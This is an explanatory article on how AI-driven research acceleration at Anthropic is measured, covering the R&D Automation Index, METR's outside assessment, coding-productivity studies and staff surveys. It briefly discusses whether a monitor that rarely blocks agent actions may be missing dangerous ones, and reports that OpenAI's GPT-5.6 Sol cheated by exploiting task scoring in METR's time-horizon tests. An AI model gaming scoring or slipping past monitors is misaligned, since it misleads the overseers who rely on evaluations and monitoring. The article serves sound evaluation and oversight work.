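In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which rates pieces of work instead of counting lines. It uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, at AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

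Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using internal records such as messages on Slack, the company's workplace chat service. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company cautioned that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

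The line between "large portions" and "most" leaves a lot to the rater's judgment. If 70% of the work is really at AL3 and 20% at AL4, a rater that promotes one AL3 task in ten will report 27% at AL4. A steady bias like this can't easily explain a rise from under 1%, though, because it would also have inflated February's figure if much of the work was already at AL3 then. A change in the records is harder to rule out. If agents now write more of the messages and documents, those records may describe the agents' part more fully than they did in February. People could test both possibilities by rating a random sample of the same records from each month without seeing the model's ratings.

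Anthropic published the index alongside figures on how it monitors its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions. That rate could be low because the agents rarely do anything dangerous or because the monitor rarely detects it when they do. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people read about 50 of those. Their findings would be better evidence of how well the monitor works than the blocking rate is, especially if people also read some unflagged transcripts.

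Anthropic says it released these measurements because the world is considering whether to slow AI development and "the public needs more information" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). The company would like other developers to publish comparable measurements regularly.

### Leading a quarter of the work without doubling the pace

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold, which Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring its own AI development. In August 2026 it said it had not reached that point. In September, the month it published the 26% figure, it still found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

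These two findings are compatible because a share of work is not a speed. Anthropic itself cites Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole. If part *i* of the work used to take a share *sᵢ* of the time and now goes *kᵢ* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / Σ (*sᵢ* / *kᵢ*)

If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, the overall speed-up would be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. Now suppose, with invented speeds, that the work Claude leads goes ten times faster, another 64% goes one and a half times faster with its help, and the last 10% is unchanged. The speed-up would then be about 1.8. Anthropic already met such a limit when Claude was producing so much code that human review became a bottleneck.

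The share of work led by AI can also rise when nothing gets faster. If a team does the same 74 tasks as before and lets an agent lead 26 small ones it would otherwise have skipped, the agent leads 26% of the team's tasks. Anthropic says Claude does some work of this kind, such as clean-up that staff had long put off.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later spent 11 weeks examining the acceleration from inside the company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) mainly uses an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Its central result, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace on well-specified tasks had doubled, though it would not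 be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

| Estimate of the acceleration | Size |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | at least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, benchmark index including unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR, range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a new model and its tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 because it includes newer models that the company had not released. The last two rows come from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

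All of these are estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, and they don't show how much of the increase AI caused. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the increase, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. Taken literally, METR's central estimates therefore also fall a little short of a doubling attributable to AI, though the uncertainty is much larger than the shortfall.

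The shortfall mattered because Anthropic had set the threshold at two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public statement in August was "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called exceeding two overall "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

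A company that sells coding agents benefits from reporting that AI writes a large share of its code, and a company with a safety threshold can benefit from reporting a low figure for acceleration. These incentives are a reason to want an outside evaluator, particularly when a result is so close to a threshold the company set itself, but they aren't evidence that Anthropic skewed either number.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic's data, but Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that revealing what drives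 the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The argument is reasonable, but it leaves the public with very little of the evidence behind METR's second opinion.

The benchmark index is itself a proxy. Notes by hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, describe it as Anthropic's adaptation of a public index, using hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

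By November, Anthropic's answer depended on whether the question was about a single model or its overall progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told prospective investors it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that the model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

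### Claude agents on an open safety problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel.

The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

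The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would give 64.6%, and recovering 97% would give 79.4%.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the two people each worked 40 hours, they had a tenth of the agents' time, so the comparison doesn't show what people could do with equal effort. It is more useful for judging what $18,000 of computing can buy.

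The grading was better than for the figures that rely on a Claude judge. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, while the agents designed every experiment. But the agents could keep trying methods until one suited this particular set-up, and Anthropic reports that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". Poor transfer would be expected if part of the score came from quirks of the smaller models, although the change of scale may have mattered for other reasons.

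The score is also an imperfect measure of the intended outcome. The researchers could calculate the ceiling only because they had the correct answers. Weak supervision will be needed most for questions nobody can yet answer, and a method that recovers 97% of the gap on questions with known answers might do worse on them. So the experiment is good evidence that agents can carry out a research project to improve a score that somebody else has defined. How much it contributes to safety depends on results with larger models.

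### From lines of code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimated what happened after developers adopted three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. The table gives the combined effect of all three, where 1 means no change.

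| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 |

A 180% rise in commits accompanied a 30% rise in releases. An advertiser could present the same tools as a seventeenfold improvement or a modest one, depending on which metric they chose.

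Nobody assigned the tools at random, and people may adopt a coding tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with somebody who had been similarly active a year earlier, both on the equivalent date and over the 12 weeks before it. They used the earlier year because many people who now appear not to use AI may be using it privately. They also ran the analysis on coding tools without AI as a placebo test. This method is much better than a before-and-after count, though the developers who adopt a tool may still differ in ways that the matching misses.

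Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by human bottlenecks. People still have to review changes and prepare releases, and extra code does little to replace that effort. Their estimate of how easily one can substitute for the other, the *elasticity of substitution*, is 0.25, where zero would mean not at all. In a simple version with equal weights, which are an invented choice, output is

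(½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

When code and review are both at 1, output is 1. Doubling code while review stays the same raises output to about 1.21, and no amount of additional code raises it above 1.26.

The software also needs users. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps rose after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues measured use by downloads or ratings, and they can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. Their data also exclude software that companies write for themselves. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code may therefore have produced more value than a similar rise on GitHub would, but we can't tell from the number of lines.

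An independent study also found that AI wrote a large share of code but increased output only slightly. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million commits, and estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. Their data release, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), gives the resulting increase in quarterly code contributions as 3.6%.

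Release counts also need to be compared with the earlier trend. According to *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026), software packages created in 2014 had 6 releases in their first year, those from 2019 had 10, and those created after ChatGPT appeared had about 13. Much of the increase therefore came before ChatGPT.

### Developers who felt faster

Some developers' figures come from asking staff how much AI helps them. METR compared such estimates with measured times in a 2025 randomised trial, which Dubach summarises. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on open-source software, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed it had cut their time by 20%.

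The slowdown, which was found in a small group of people using the tools of early 2025, is now out of date. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR had new data on "how AI accelerates software developers", and its assessment in November concluded that AI was probably causing most of a large acceleration at Anthropic. The error in the programmers' self-assessment is more likely to persist, because people still can't observe how long a task would have taken them without AI.

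Anthropic cites METR's research on this when it discusses its own survey. In March 2026 it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic had used an earlier staff survey in a risk report, and METR (2026) objected that the results were little evidence about the level of risk, because of how the survey was framed and because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and calibrated answers are hard to get in such surveys.

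The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. Even if every answer were accurate, researchers who finish their own part 12 times sooner may then have to wait for computing time or for somebody to review the result. The individual figure therefore can't be used in place of the company's, since a twelvefold gain for individuals could produce only a twofold gain for the company.

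### Three time horizons for one model

Outside graders also must make choices that can greatly change a result. METR's best-known measure is a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating.

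The highest figure is almost 24 times the lowest, which is more than four and a half doublings. Anthropic says time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the choice of how to score cheating makes as much difference as about a year and a half of progress.

Under the evaluator's-intent rule that NIST applies to its own tests, the model would get no credit for a task it passed by exploiting the scoring. That favours the lower end for a reader who wants to know what work the model can be trusted to do. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it properly, so counting every such run as a failure may understate its ability. The two higher figures are also weaker because they lie far above 16 hours, and METR had described an earlier model's horizon of "at least" 16 hours as near the top of what it could measure without new tasks.
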